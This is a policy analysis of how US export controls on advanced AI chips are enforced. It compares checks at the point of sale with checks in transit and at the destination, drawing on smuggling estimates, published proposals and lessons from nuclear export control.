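# Upstream and Downstream Enforcement of Export Controls on Advanced Computing Hardware

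## How advanced chips are sold, shipped and controlled

Export controls are laws that forbid a seller to send certain goods abroad, or to certain buyers abroad, without government permission. The United States has applied them to the most capable AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep the chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, tightened the controls a year later through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS writes and enforces most US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

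Controlled chips still reach China through diversion, which means sending hardware to a buyer, place or use other than the declared and permitted one. Diversion usually involves a front company, which buys in its own name for a concealed buyer, and a delivery address in a third country. Governments can act upstream, at the sale or before the goods leave the country they first ship from, or downstream, in transit countries and at the declared destination. People who work on enforcement disagree about which should get the limited money and inspectors. Much of the disagreement is about who has the goods at each stage and who has the paperwork that would reveal diversion.

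### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its server chips but does not make them. A foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), etches the silicon, and the foundry or a separate packaging firm joins it to its memory. These firms hold the goods at this stage, and their export-control records concern what the chip is. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption with a performance data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or, under certain conditions, by attesting that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries also report information about authorised designers to BIS. These measures guard against a designer who misdescribes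 a chip, but they do little to prevent later diversion because a foundry rarely knows which building a chip will end up in.

Nvidia sells the finished chips, often already mounted on boards, to a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus. The server maker assembles the machine, gives it a serial number, and sells it to the final customer or to a distributor or reseller, who may sell it again. These sales leave commercial records, namely a purchase order, an invoice, and whatever information the seller has collected about the customer. The end user, the organisation that will possess and use the hardware, may appear in them only as a name the buyer supplied. The records stay with the seller unless the sale needs a licence, in which case BIS sees part of them. The regulations as of August 2026, as republished by the trade rules website CustomsMobile, required licence applicants to attach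 the purchase order, and BIS generally capped the licensed quantity at the quantity ordered.

The procurement stage runs from a buyer's first enquiry to the seller's release of the goods. During this stage the seller carries out due diligence, which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two main smuggling routes, both of which start with a purchase that looks ordinary. On one route, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and pass on a portion. The second route must be harder for a seller to spot, since the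 customer does run a cloud business.

A freight forwarder, a company that arranges carriage for others, then collects the crates. The departure stage covers packing, the export declaration, customs control and loading at the first port or airport. For a shipment from the United States, the exporter or its forwarder files Electronic Export Information in the government's Automated Export System. An exporter who thinks the sale needs no licence enters the symbol NLR, "no license required". BIS treats this as a certification by the exporter, though no official need have looked at the sale beforehand. The airline or shipping line takes custody and issues an air waybill or a bill of lading, which identifies the party due to receive the goods. That party may be a warehouse or another forwarder. BIS's definition of a "single shipment" allows for such intermediaries by counting goods that move together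 to one intermediate consignee as one shipment, even if they have several final recipients. A server that goes from a Taiwanese factory to Singapore never enters the American filing system, because Taiwan's customs service takes the export declaration.

During the transit stage, between departure and final delivery, the goods move through third countries. A second forwarder may store them, a local importer may declare them, and a new exporter may send them out again under a new declaration. Transshipment, or moving goods through an intermediate country, is common and usually lawful, so a smuggler's shipments can blend in with legitimate ones. Each customs service sees its own leg of the journey. A supplier can pass information further along by giving its customer a certificate stating that a foreign-made item falls under US rules. The regulations include a model certificate, which CustomsMobile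 reproduces. The certificate can inform an honest customer but adds nothing for a dishonest one who already knows the rules apply.

The post-delivery stage begins when someone reports the hardware as delivered to its declared user, even if the servers never arrived. By then a data-centre operator should hold the machines, and a delivery receipt, a site inventory and the server maker's support records should agree.

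### Which goods and which sales need a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its main powers, and BIS uses them through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a numbered list of controlled goods. Category 3A090 covers the chips. It relies chiefly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

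Total processing performance (TPP) is a theoretical peak, summed across all the processing units on a chip. A chip capable of 300 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, the threshold for paragraph 3A090.a. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under that paragraph if its "performance density", roughly TPP per square millimetre of silicon, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, buyers could get round the threshold by combining many small, efficient chips. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some weaker data-centre chips.

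Category 4A090 covers computers that contain a 3A090 chip, and several other categories have a paragraph ending in ".z" that works the same way. A server is therefore controlled because of the chips inside it, and a new chassis or label does not change its status.

Whether the sale of a controlled server needs a licence depends on where the server is going and who owns the buyer. Sellers need a licence for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS lists as Country Group D:5, and for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4. Since BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect in November, they also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS guidance (2026) confirms that sellers need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever it operates. For most of the period in which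 the known smuggling took place, an independent data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy without a licence, but a Chinese-owned one could not. A Chinese-owned buyer could hide its ownership by using a front company that looked independent.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that face extra restrictions. In 2025 it wrote a rule to extend these restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

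Chips that require an export licence can sometimes still be sold to China. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to China case by case. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. Officials presume they will deny licences for more powerful chips and for any reexport, meaning shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An exporter might therefore get permission to send an H200 from California to Shanghai, but would almost certainly not get it to send the same chip from Kuala Lumpur. Shipping a chip to China through a third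 country without a licence remains illegal, even if American exporters can sometimes sell the same model there openly.

Some prohibitions depend on what the seller knows about the end use or the end user. BIS defines "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who suspects that a customer is buying for someone in Shenzhen and therefore stops asking can count as knowing, while one who made honest checks and was fooled by a good forgery generally does not. An investigator who finds diverted servers still has to establish whether the seller knew, which depends on emails, call records and what the seller's file contained at the time.

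Most of these chips are made outside the United States, and American jurisdiction over them rests on the foreign direct product rules. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) describes these rules as the test of whether a foreign-made item falls under the regulations. Roughly, an item is covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product, and if its destination is within the scope of the particular rule. For advanced computing items the scope is worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A server assembled in Taiwan with Taiwanese-made chips and sold in Singapore can therefore remain under US law when it changes hands inside Singapore (an "in-country transfer") and when it leaves for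 China. However, American officers cannot open a crate in a Singaporean warehouse unless Singapore agrees, and selling the chips inside China breaks no local law.

### Detection, interdiction and deterrence

Three aims of enforcement are easily confused. Detection means learning that diversion is under way or has happened. Interdiction means stopping a particular transaction or shipment, by refusing, detaining or seizing it. Deterrence means keeping people from attempting diversion by making them expect to lose the goods, the money or their freedom.

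Detection, interdiction and deterrence can each happen without the others. A cautious seller may refuse a suspicious order and never learn whether the buyer was a front. An investigator may reconstruct a scheme a year after the last server crossed the border, too late to seize anything, but the prosecution may still deter the next broker. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives a reason to expect much more detection than interdiction, because catching a repeat offender once can expose all the earlier deliveries. Late checks may therefore detect many diversions while stopping very few, so a fair comparison between stages has to count detections and interdictions separately.

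### How much hardware gets through

Epoch's report also gives the fullest public estimate of the total. It measures computing hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing performance. Epoch gathered evidence of diverted or missing chips from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025. These chips total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China lawfully imported or made itself. The count excludes diversion attempts known to have failed.

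Two sets of allegations make up roughly nine-tenths of the total. The larger involves people at Supermicro, who the US Justice Department alleges steered $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. The other set concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly recent models, would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not show where the chips went, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from zero to 50,000.

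To estimate the total smuggled, Epoch built two models and ran each as a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random values for every uncertain input and recording the spread of results. The first model starts from the diversion cases. It discounts them for error and exaggeration, with a median assumption that reporting is 80% accurate, then scales up to account for unreported smuggling. The assumed share detected has a median of about 25%. Its 90% range is 10% to 80% in the main text, though a note in the report puts the upper end at 60%. The median estimate is about 530,000, below the 1.2 million that comes from dividing 300,000 by 25%, because the model discounts the big cases before scaling up.

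The second model starts with the grey market inside China and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it uses ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Epoch allowed for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when Washington had blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It then scaled up the result to include hardware that end users bring in without going through vendors, assuming that vendors handle about 82% of the total. The model gives a median of about 700,000.

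Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on diversion cases, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the upper end would be more than half. An earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 alone had a median of around 140,000 chips.

The estimate's order of magnitude seems sound, since the total would fall to a few tens of thousands only if the indictments and the journalism were largely wrong. The median is much less certain. The diversion model depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch drew on studies of tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that chip smuggling resembles financial crime more than drug running. That is plausible, but it is an analogy. The agreement between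 the models is also weaker support than it looks, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Averaging the draws also narrows the combined range and raises its median, as Epoch acknowledges.

The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet. Until November 2026, US rules generally did not restrict such rentals, based on a 2009 BIS opinion that Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes. The estimate also stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch thinks the break-up of several large operations may have reduced the flow since then.

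The detection rate matters more than the total amount of smuggling in the argument over where to enforce. If the rate is near 80%, most smuggling has led to an indictment or an investigation, and the known cases are a fair guide to how diversion works. If it is near 10%, the known cases are a small sample of schemes that failed, and the successful schemes may have diverted chips from the legitimate supply chain at different points.

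## The case for stopping diversion before goods leave

Besides studying known cases, analysts can judge where enforcement works best by examining the smuggler's options. Barath Harithas did this in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He listed ways to move a controlled chip, judged how likely each was to escape notice, and concluded that enforcement should concentrate on the sale and the first port.

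### Eleven tactics in four stages

Harithas divides a smuggling operation into initial procurement (the purchase), evasion of customs controls and port exit (both in the departure stage), and transshipment (the transit stage). He has no separate stage for diversion after a reported delivery. The table gives his ratings, where "high" means sellers or officials will probably miss the tactic.

| Stage | Tactic | Likelihood of evading detection | Main reason |
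|---|---|---|---|
| Initial procurement | Front, shell and dormant "shelf" companies | Medium–high | Good forgeries can mislead even advanced screening software |
| Initial procurement | Buying surplus stock from smaller resellers | High | Small sellers lack trained staff and costly databases |
| Evasion of customs controls | Bribing customs officials | High | Officials in some ports earn very little |
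| Evasion of customs controls | Human carriers | Low | Body scanners and trained screeners catch many of them |
| Evasion of customs controls | Hiding chips among ordinary goods | Medium–high | Routine checks are cursory, though X-rays can reveal chips |
| Evasion of customs controls | Hiding chips in electrical products | Medium–high | On an X-ray the chips look like normal parts |
| Evasion of customs controls | Taking chips apart | High | Fragments attract little attention, but the chip no longer works |
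| Port exit | Small private couriers | Medium–high | Their screening is weaker, though patrols trust them less |
| Port exit | Adding chips to another firm's container | High | The shipper's own papers are genuine |
| Port exit | Submersible vessels | High | Radar and sonar struggle to find them |
| Transshipment | Routing through several countries | High | Gaps between national customs services add up |

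For most tactics, Harithas rates two kinds of detection separately, then gives an overall judgement. He rates front companies, for example, "high" against human checks and "medium–high" against software that traces owners and payments. He calls his findings mostly qualitative, and they are not based on measured detection rates. Several of his examples come from the cocaine trade, but the one "low" rating is supported by a case from the chip trade. In March 2023, customs officers at Gongbei, a crossing from Macau into mainland China, noticed a man's strange gait and found 239 processors wrapped around his body.

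Harithas infers from the ratings that evasion becomes harder to detect from the first stage to the last, and that early interdiction therefore works better than reactive enforcement. The ratings rise only slightly, however, and whether earlier checks stop more diversion needs a separate test. He also argues from how transshipment works. He grants that one bad forgery can ruin an operation, but smugglers can pick the port with the weakest checks and change carrier, papers and owner at each stop, so an extra border does not necessarily make them more likely to be caught. An investigator who follows them needs help from one government after another, and often a specific tip, while one who starts at the sale needs one firm's files.

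Chips also suit smugglers better than most controlled technology does. By Harithas's figures, one small freight box can hold 609 H100s, worth about $24 million at roughly $40,000 each. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on silicon, costs $350 million, travels in 13 truck-sized containers and needs extensive support after the sale. If an H100 sold on the black market for three times its retail price, as in Harithas's hypothetical, the markup would be $80,000 a chip, enough to pay for a long, roundabout route.

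The largest schemes alleged since 2024 have involved whole servers, which are too large to hide on a courier's body. The alleged Supermicro scheme, for example, depended on orders that looked legitimate. Several of the concealment tactics in the table therefore matter less than their ratings suggest, and the procurement tactics matter more, which supports the case for upstream enforcement.

### Approved sellers and carriers

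Harithas proposes measures covering the stages from sale to port, starting with compulsory certification. Distributors, authorised server makers, resellers and logistics firms would attend a workshop run by BIS specialists and customs officials from partner countries. There they would learn the rules and warning signs, such as a steel mill ordering advanced chips or a buyer declining installation. Firms that passed a test would join an approved list. They would take a refresher course at least once a year, and could lose their certificate if an audit found their checks negligent.

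Certification is mainly for small resellers that break the rules through ignorance or lack of staff. It would do much less to prevent a scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro, where people inside the company are accused of arranging the sales.

Next, the buyer would have to choose a logistics firm from a prescreened list and name it at the point of sale. Otherwise, the seller would have to cancel the order. To get on the list, a firm would need a good five-year record, modern screening equipment, background checks on its staff and sound finances. Its routes would also count, with direct shipment preferred to transshipment.

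Every sale would then produce a digital waybill, an electronic transport document with a unique code that states the item, quantity, value, origin, destination and logistics firm. Customs officers would sign it at each checkpoint, so if a smuggler altered the declaration along the way, it would no longer match the original. Harithas prefers this to a registry of individual chips, partly because Intel faced a privacy backlash in 1999 after giving every Pentium III processor its own serial number, and dropped the feature from later models.

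Finally, logistics firms would report to BIS every month on any consignment not received within two to four weeks, to expose gaps between recorded sales and actual shipments. Suppose a company buys 50 servers, names a carrier and never hands them over. BIS would learn from the carrier's report which seller and buyer to visit. But if a four-week limit expired just after a monthly report, BIS would not learn of the missing servers until about two months after the sale, when they might already be in China. The reports would therefore detect diversion more often than they stopped it, although BIS could still block the same buyer's next order.

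The system would also miss diversion by a front company that took delivery as declared and then passed the goods on. Harithas accepts that some shell companies will beat the checks and that smugglers will try to forge waybills. He wants to make evasion costlier and honest compliance more likely. To win firms over, he would give sellers a share of the fee on each waybill and offer faster customs treatment to carriers that submit to BIS audits. He also proposes help for customs services in third countries, which is a downstream measure.

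All these steps reverse the usual default. Under a blacklist such as BIS's Entity List, a company can trade freely until officials name it, and by then its owners may have switched to another company. Daniel Salisbury, a researcher at King's College London, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* that a blacklisted company is likely to change its name first. When American prosecutors indicted Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, they had to list 13 company names and eight personal aliases.

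Under preapproval, a firm cannot sell or carry controlled chips until someone has vetted it, so a smuggler who loses an approved courier company cannot replace it the next week with one that has no history. BIS already takes a similar approach to the chip designers that foundries serve. But Harithas would preapprove only sellers and carriers, leaving buyers to the sellers' due diligence. A new front company could still place an order with a certified reseller, and the reseller would have to recognize it as a front.

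Harithas returned to the idea in CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, an essay addressed to the next US administration. He combines certification, waybills and approved carriers into a single "preapprovals regime", but claims less for its effect on chips than he did before. He now argues that enforcement should go first to goods for which compliance is easiest to achieve, above all chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML sold only 53 of its most advanced lithography machines in 2023, while Nvidia shipped more than a million leading-edge chips. In his view, chip controls can at best make chips more expensive for China in the short run. By that standard, upstream enforcement succeeds if it reduces the number of smuggled chips and raises their price, even if some always get through.

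### Few sellers and many routes

Checks at or soon after the first sale also cover the most hardware for the least effort, because few firms are involved at that stage. Japan has Nvidia's largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region, yet Harithas counted only five official distributors, three authorised server makers and ten authorised resellers there. A small team could inspect the files of all 18, whereas no team could watch every warehouse, forwarder and flight between Japan and China. This advantage shrinks with each resale, because an authorised firm may sell surplus stock to a smaller dealer that nobody has vetted.

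US jurisdiction is also stronger at the early stages. BIS can demand records from an American seller, fine it or bar it from exporting without asking another government. A distributor in Singapore or Taiwan is harder to reach, but it depends on its supplier for stock. Salisbury suggested that large companies in other sensitive trades use that dependence by dealing only with firms that have a working compliance system. Nvidia and the big server makers could do the same with their resellers.

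When a seller refuses a suspicious order, the chips go to another customer, but a prosecution after delivery leaves them running in China. Chung (2025), in the legal and security publication Lawfare, criticised US enforcement for investigating and punishing past violations instead of looking for known smuggling methods in advance.

In 2026 this criticism turned to sales inside the United States. In *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that enforcement should move from the airport to the factory. He writes that American law aims to stop controlled chips from leaving the country but does not stop Chinese firms from buying them inside the United States. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, points to the same gap. Burnham adds that prosecutors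 often charge smugglers only with evading customs enforcement. He wants Congress to require closer checks on customers before goods reach customs.

The gap is narrower than it sounds, because US regulations already forbid anyone, including a domestic seller, to sell an item knowing that an illegal export is about to follow. But sellers have no general duty to find out whether one will. A domestic rule would also miss servers that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Southeast Asia. FDD (2026) raised the problem of overseas sales in June, after new US guidance on exports to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The guidance did not require chip producers to check that their orders were not going to such subsidiaries.

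The government's limited enforcement budget strengthens the argument for making sellers do more of the work. Burnham puts federal spending on export control enforcement at $122 million in 2025, about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro allegations. CNAS estimated that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget, and it too recommended stronger due diligence requirements. Sellers would pay for most of those checks, so BIS's investigators would be free to work on cases that sellers could not resolve.

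### What nuclear suppliers learned

Governments tried to make sellers their first line of defence long before AI chips existed. States seeking nuclear weapons bought pumps, valves and machine tools abroad through trading companies. In 2023, CNAS compared chip smuggling with Iranian and North Korean nuclear procurement.

In the 1980s, some suppliers did nothing to stop diversion. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) describes how Iraqi buyers approached two German companies in 1987 for a foundry, supposedly to work tungsten. David Albright runs the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear proliferation. His account relies on Khidir Hamza, who then headed Iraq's work on building the nuclear weapon itself. According to Hamza, the companies said openly during the negotiations that they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes,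 but still bid about $120 million. Iraq declined the offer.

Later measures also had weaknesses. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, his 2007 testimony to Congress, Albright said that poor intelligence and the law of the high seas had limited the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop suspect cargoes. The courts were also slow. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) describes how prosecutors struggled to get foreign witnesses and evidence against the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge programme. The few people they convicted generally served between a few months and a few years. In *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, Albright, Brannan and Stricker concluded that depending on the last line of defence was risky, and called for corporate vigilance and early detection.

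Early detection usually began with an enquiry, a customer's request for a price. An enquiry can give a name, an item, a quantity and sometimes an end user before anyone places an order. In *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement*, Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009) followed one example at a large European maker of vacuum equipment. In October 2006, a trading company they suspected of buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme sent the same request for pumps and repair kits to several of the manufacturer's sales agents in Europe. It also sent a second request to the manufacturer's German office. Two days later, a company in Dubai sent that second request, word for word, to the offices in Germany and Singapore.

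Each office saw what could have been an ordinary customer. The manufacturer's central export control office collected suspicious enquiries from all of them and saw the pattern. It told the agents not to fill the orders and notified the authorities. The company estimated that smuggling networks sent fewer than one in a thousand of the enquiries it received. The refusal did not deter the two trading companies, which kept looking for similar goods in 2007 and 2008.

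Britain and Germany built national systems around companies' reports of suspicious enquiries. British officials kept in touch with more than 2,000 companies, trade associations and academic institutions, according to Albright, Stricker and Wood. German officials gave companies confidential warnings about particular buyers and methods, and companies passed on suspicious enquiries in return. A firm that cooperated regularly and then made a bad sale by mistake was unlikely to face prosecution. This leniency mattered because a firm that fears punishment has a reason not to report its doubts.

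In 2011 the British government began to fund Project Alpha at King's College London, which Ian Stewart ran from day to day. In *Antiproliferation*, Stewart (2012) argued that almost all firms want to avoid helping weapons programmes but often lack the systems, expertise and information to recognise trade that would help them. Over two years the project worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, later published the project's guidelines as an example of good practice.

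These efforts stopped some sales, but buyers often found other sellers. Over one year in 2008 and 2009, German manufacturers received more than 40 Iranian requests for pressure transducers, gauges used in centrifuge plants, and German officials worked with the firms to prevent any sales. In 2009, a Chinese company arranged for a distributor in Taiwan to buy 108 European-made transducers. The distributor told the manufacturer that they were for a user in China, then sent them to Iran. Earlier, in 2002 and 2003, a European manufacturer had reported suspicious requests for valves, but officials took more than a year to agree that the valves could be for centrifuges and to warn others. In the meantime, Iran bought them from less careful suppliers.

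This is displacement, in which a smuggler switches to another seller, route or method when controls tighten on the first. Albright and his co-authors still count the reporting systems as a success, because Iran found it much harder to buy from responsible firms and governments learned what its programme needed. Their judgement is reasonable, although they rely on individual cases and do not estimate how much Iran failed to obtain.

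Licensed exports can also be diverted. Bowen's *The Private Sector as a Non-Proliferation Asset* describes how pressure gauges made by the American company MKS turned up in Iran's centrifuge programme. MKS had licences to export them to a Chinese distributor, but someone had falsified the end-user undertaking. MKS responded by adopting what it calls a "Controlled Delivery" model for its supply chain.

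Vigilance also costs money. In a British government survey of more than 500 exporters in 2009, which Salisbury cites, 82% put the cost at 1% to 10% of revenue, and another 12% put it higher. In the United States, companies worried that customers they reported might sue them, and intelligence agencies hesitated to share what they knew. Albright, Stricker and Wood proposed giving firms immunity from such lawsuits, which American law already gave to banks that report suspicious customers.

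Chip sellers could fairly easily copy the vacuum company's central office. One of Harithas's hypothetical front companies spreads its purchases over many suppliers so that no single order looks large, and only someone who sees all the orders can work out the total. Nvidia is better placed to see all the orders than any valve maker, provided its resellers tell it who their customers are.

Suspicious orders would be harder to spot than they were in the nuclear trade. A trading company with no factory has little obvious use for centrifuge valves, while several hundred AI servers are a normal order for a new cloud company. Refusing an order also achieves less. One vigilant supplier could hold up a whole nuclear programme because a centrifuge plant cannot run without its valves, whereas a Chinese developer that fails to get 500 servers can still use the ones it has.

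## The case for enforcement along the route and at the destination

Checks on buyers can stop diversion only if the sale shows some sign of it. Suppose that in early 2025 an independent Malaysian cloud company bought 500 AI servers to serve its own customers. Six months later it lost a big contract and sold 200 of them to a broker, who sent them to Shenzhen. The original sale needed no licence, and everything the buyer told the seller was true. The offence began when the servers left the company, so no earlier check could have found it.

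The case for downstream enforcement starts from sales in which the buyer redirects the chips after import. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) note that Chinese buyers of licensed H200s could do this.

It is probably more common for the buyer to lie from the start in a sale that still looks lawful. The Wire China, a business magazine, describes one such case, which American investigators called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who has pleaded guilty, bought Nvidia hardware from Lenovo through a Houston shell company. In October 2024 he bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was American, but according to court documents the real buyer was in Shenzhen. Lenovo told the magazine that this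 was a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork.

In that case, there was a lie about the end user for early checks to detect. Early checks have nothing to detect only when an honest buyer later decides to divert the hardware, and nobody has measured how often that happens. Court cases probably understate it, since prosecutors can prove intent most easily when the plan came before the purchase.

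The November 2026 licensing rule also weakens the argument for downstream enforcement. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule brings much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Officials should now see an order for Malaysia before the goods ship. But a front company can lie to a licensing officer as easily as to a seller, and the rule came too late for servers already abroad, which only downstream enforcement can still stop from reaching China.

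### What sellers cannot see

CNAS thinks most smuggling probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. If so, even excellent checks by Nvidia and its direct partners may come one or two sales too early. In the Gatekeeper case, two of the loads bound for a New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts, not from Hsu, so Lenovo could not have stopped them even by refusing all of Hsu's orders.

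Sellers also have little reason to look further. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, and according to CNAS, BIS is reportedly reluctant to use its power to fine companies for violations they did not know about. A company that investigates its customers' customers therefore spends money and may learn something that makes it liable. Nvidia did announce expanded export control programmes on 30 November 2026 (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress.

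A seller's own staff may be involved in smuggling. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) draws that lesson from the charges against three people connected to Supermicro, one of them a co-founder. An outside inspector at the destination does not depend on the seller's honesty but can still be fooled. The same defendants allegedly set up dummy servers for auditors to count.

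### What later checks add

An import declaration or a count of machines in a data centre is closer to a record of what happened to the goods than a purchase order, which records what the buyer promised to do with them. For example, the gap between Megaspeed's reported imports and Nvidia's count at its sites could be found only after delivery. Megaspeed was still under investigation in November 2026, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026).

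The evidence of resale inside China that Epoch AI used, which includes sales contracts and photographs of chips, is better at showing that chips were smuggled than at showing how. A genuine photograph of a banned server in Shenzhen leaves little doubt that someone smuggled it, but may not show who sold it or which route it took.

Seizures are another attraction of acting late. A buyer whose order a seller refuses keeps his money and can try elsewhere, while a smuggler who loses a shipment has usually paid for it. If he buys at cost *c*, sells at price *p* and loses a share *q* of his shipments, he breaks even when

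q = 1 − c/p

This leaves out fines and other expenses. At the threefold price in Harithas's hypothetical, officials would have to seize two-thirds of shipments to wipe out the profit. Reported markups are much smaller. CNAS describes a $120 million order for servers containing about 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. If the retail price is $40,000, the break-even seizure rate is 20%, and counting the cost of the servers would lower it further. Officials might therefore deter a good deal of smuggling without catching most of it, although a fall in supply would raise the price and make the remaining trade more profitable.

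This is a good argument for seizing goods, but not necessarily for seizing them downstream, because a smuggler loses as much from a seizure in Atlanta as from one in Singapore. Both main seizures in the Gatekeeper case happened inside the United States. In February 2025, BIS agents detained 32 baseboards in Atlanta, worth about $6 million at the order's average price. Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York. In May, acting on a tip, agents quietly removed chips from the New Jersey warehouse. Members of the ring thought thieves had taken them, and investigators say an associate paid $1 million to get them back.

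A lasting duty to account for hardware could deter diversion even without seizures. CNAS describes a case, first reported by The Information, in which a broker helped a Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian company and rented data-centre space to house 2,400 H100s temporarily in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later. A follow-up inspection would have revealed the diversion, which a single visit soon after delivery would have missed.

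If each quarterly visit had a 20% chance of exposing missing servers, a smuggler would have about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of escaping detection at all twelve visits over three years. The real chance would be higher, since a trick that works on one inspector will often work on the next. But the smuggler would have to pay to keep up the pretence for years.

David Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that more resources would bring "better accountability of licensed trade abroad" and so stronger deterrence. BIS has already fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers of goods within a foreign country to firms on the Entity List. Peters thinks the maximum civil penalty is too low. It is currently twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Raising it would deter buyers with something to lose, such as a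 cloud company that owns buildings and wants to buy Nvidia's next chip, but would have little effect on a shell company that closes after one delivery.

### Intelligence, customs and verification

People who want more enforcement after the hardware ships disagree about who should do it. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, suggests placing about ten specialists from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies inside BIS. They would continuously map smuggling routes, follow payments and trace shell companies, whereas BIS now relies largely on one-off reports. Chung, a former intelligence officer, thinks agreements between agencies would be enough to start, without new legislation or budget allocations.

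Chung wants to use what the team learns to prevent sales as well as to break up networks. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign firms whose legitimacy it cannot confirm, and the team would keep adding suspects with links to the Chinese government. The team would also declassify warning signs, such as patterns in the names of shell companies, and pass them to exporters. Evidence gathered downstream would thus help stop sales upstream, where sellers' checks are limited because each seller sees only its own customers.

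Chung admits that ten people could not cover the whole trade. The upstream system could also suffer, because companies may report less to BIS if they think intelligence agencies will read their commercial secrets. He proposes keeping company reports from the intelligence staff, which may reassure lawyers at Nvidia but probably would not reassure a distributor in Malaysia.

Enforcement along the route and at the destination has wide support. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025) reports that the White House's AI Action Plan called for closer work with intelligence agencies and more end-use monitoring in high-risk countries, especially those without a BIS officer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends posting American attachés in transshipment hubs and running joint investigations with customs services in countries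 such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. None of these proposals includes an estimate of how many chips it would stop.

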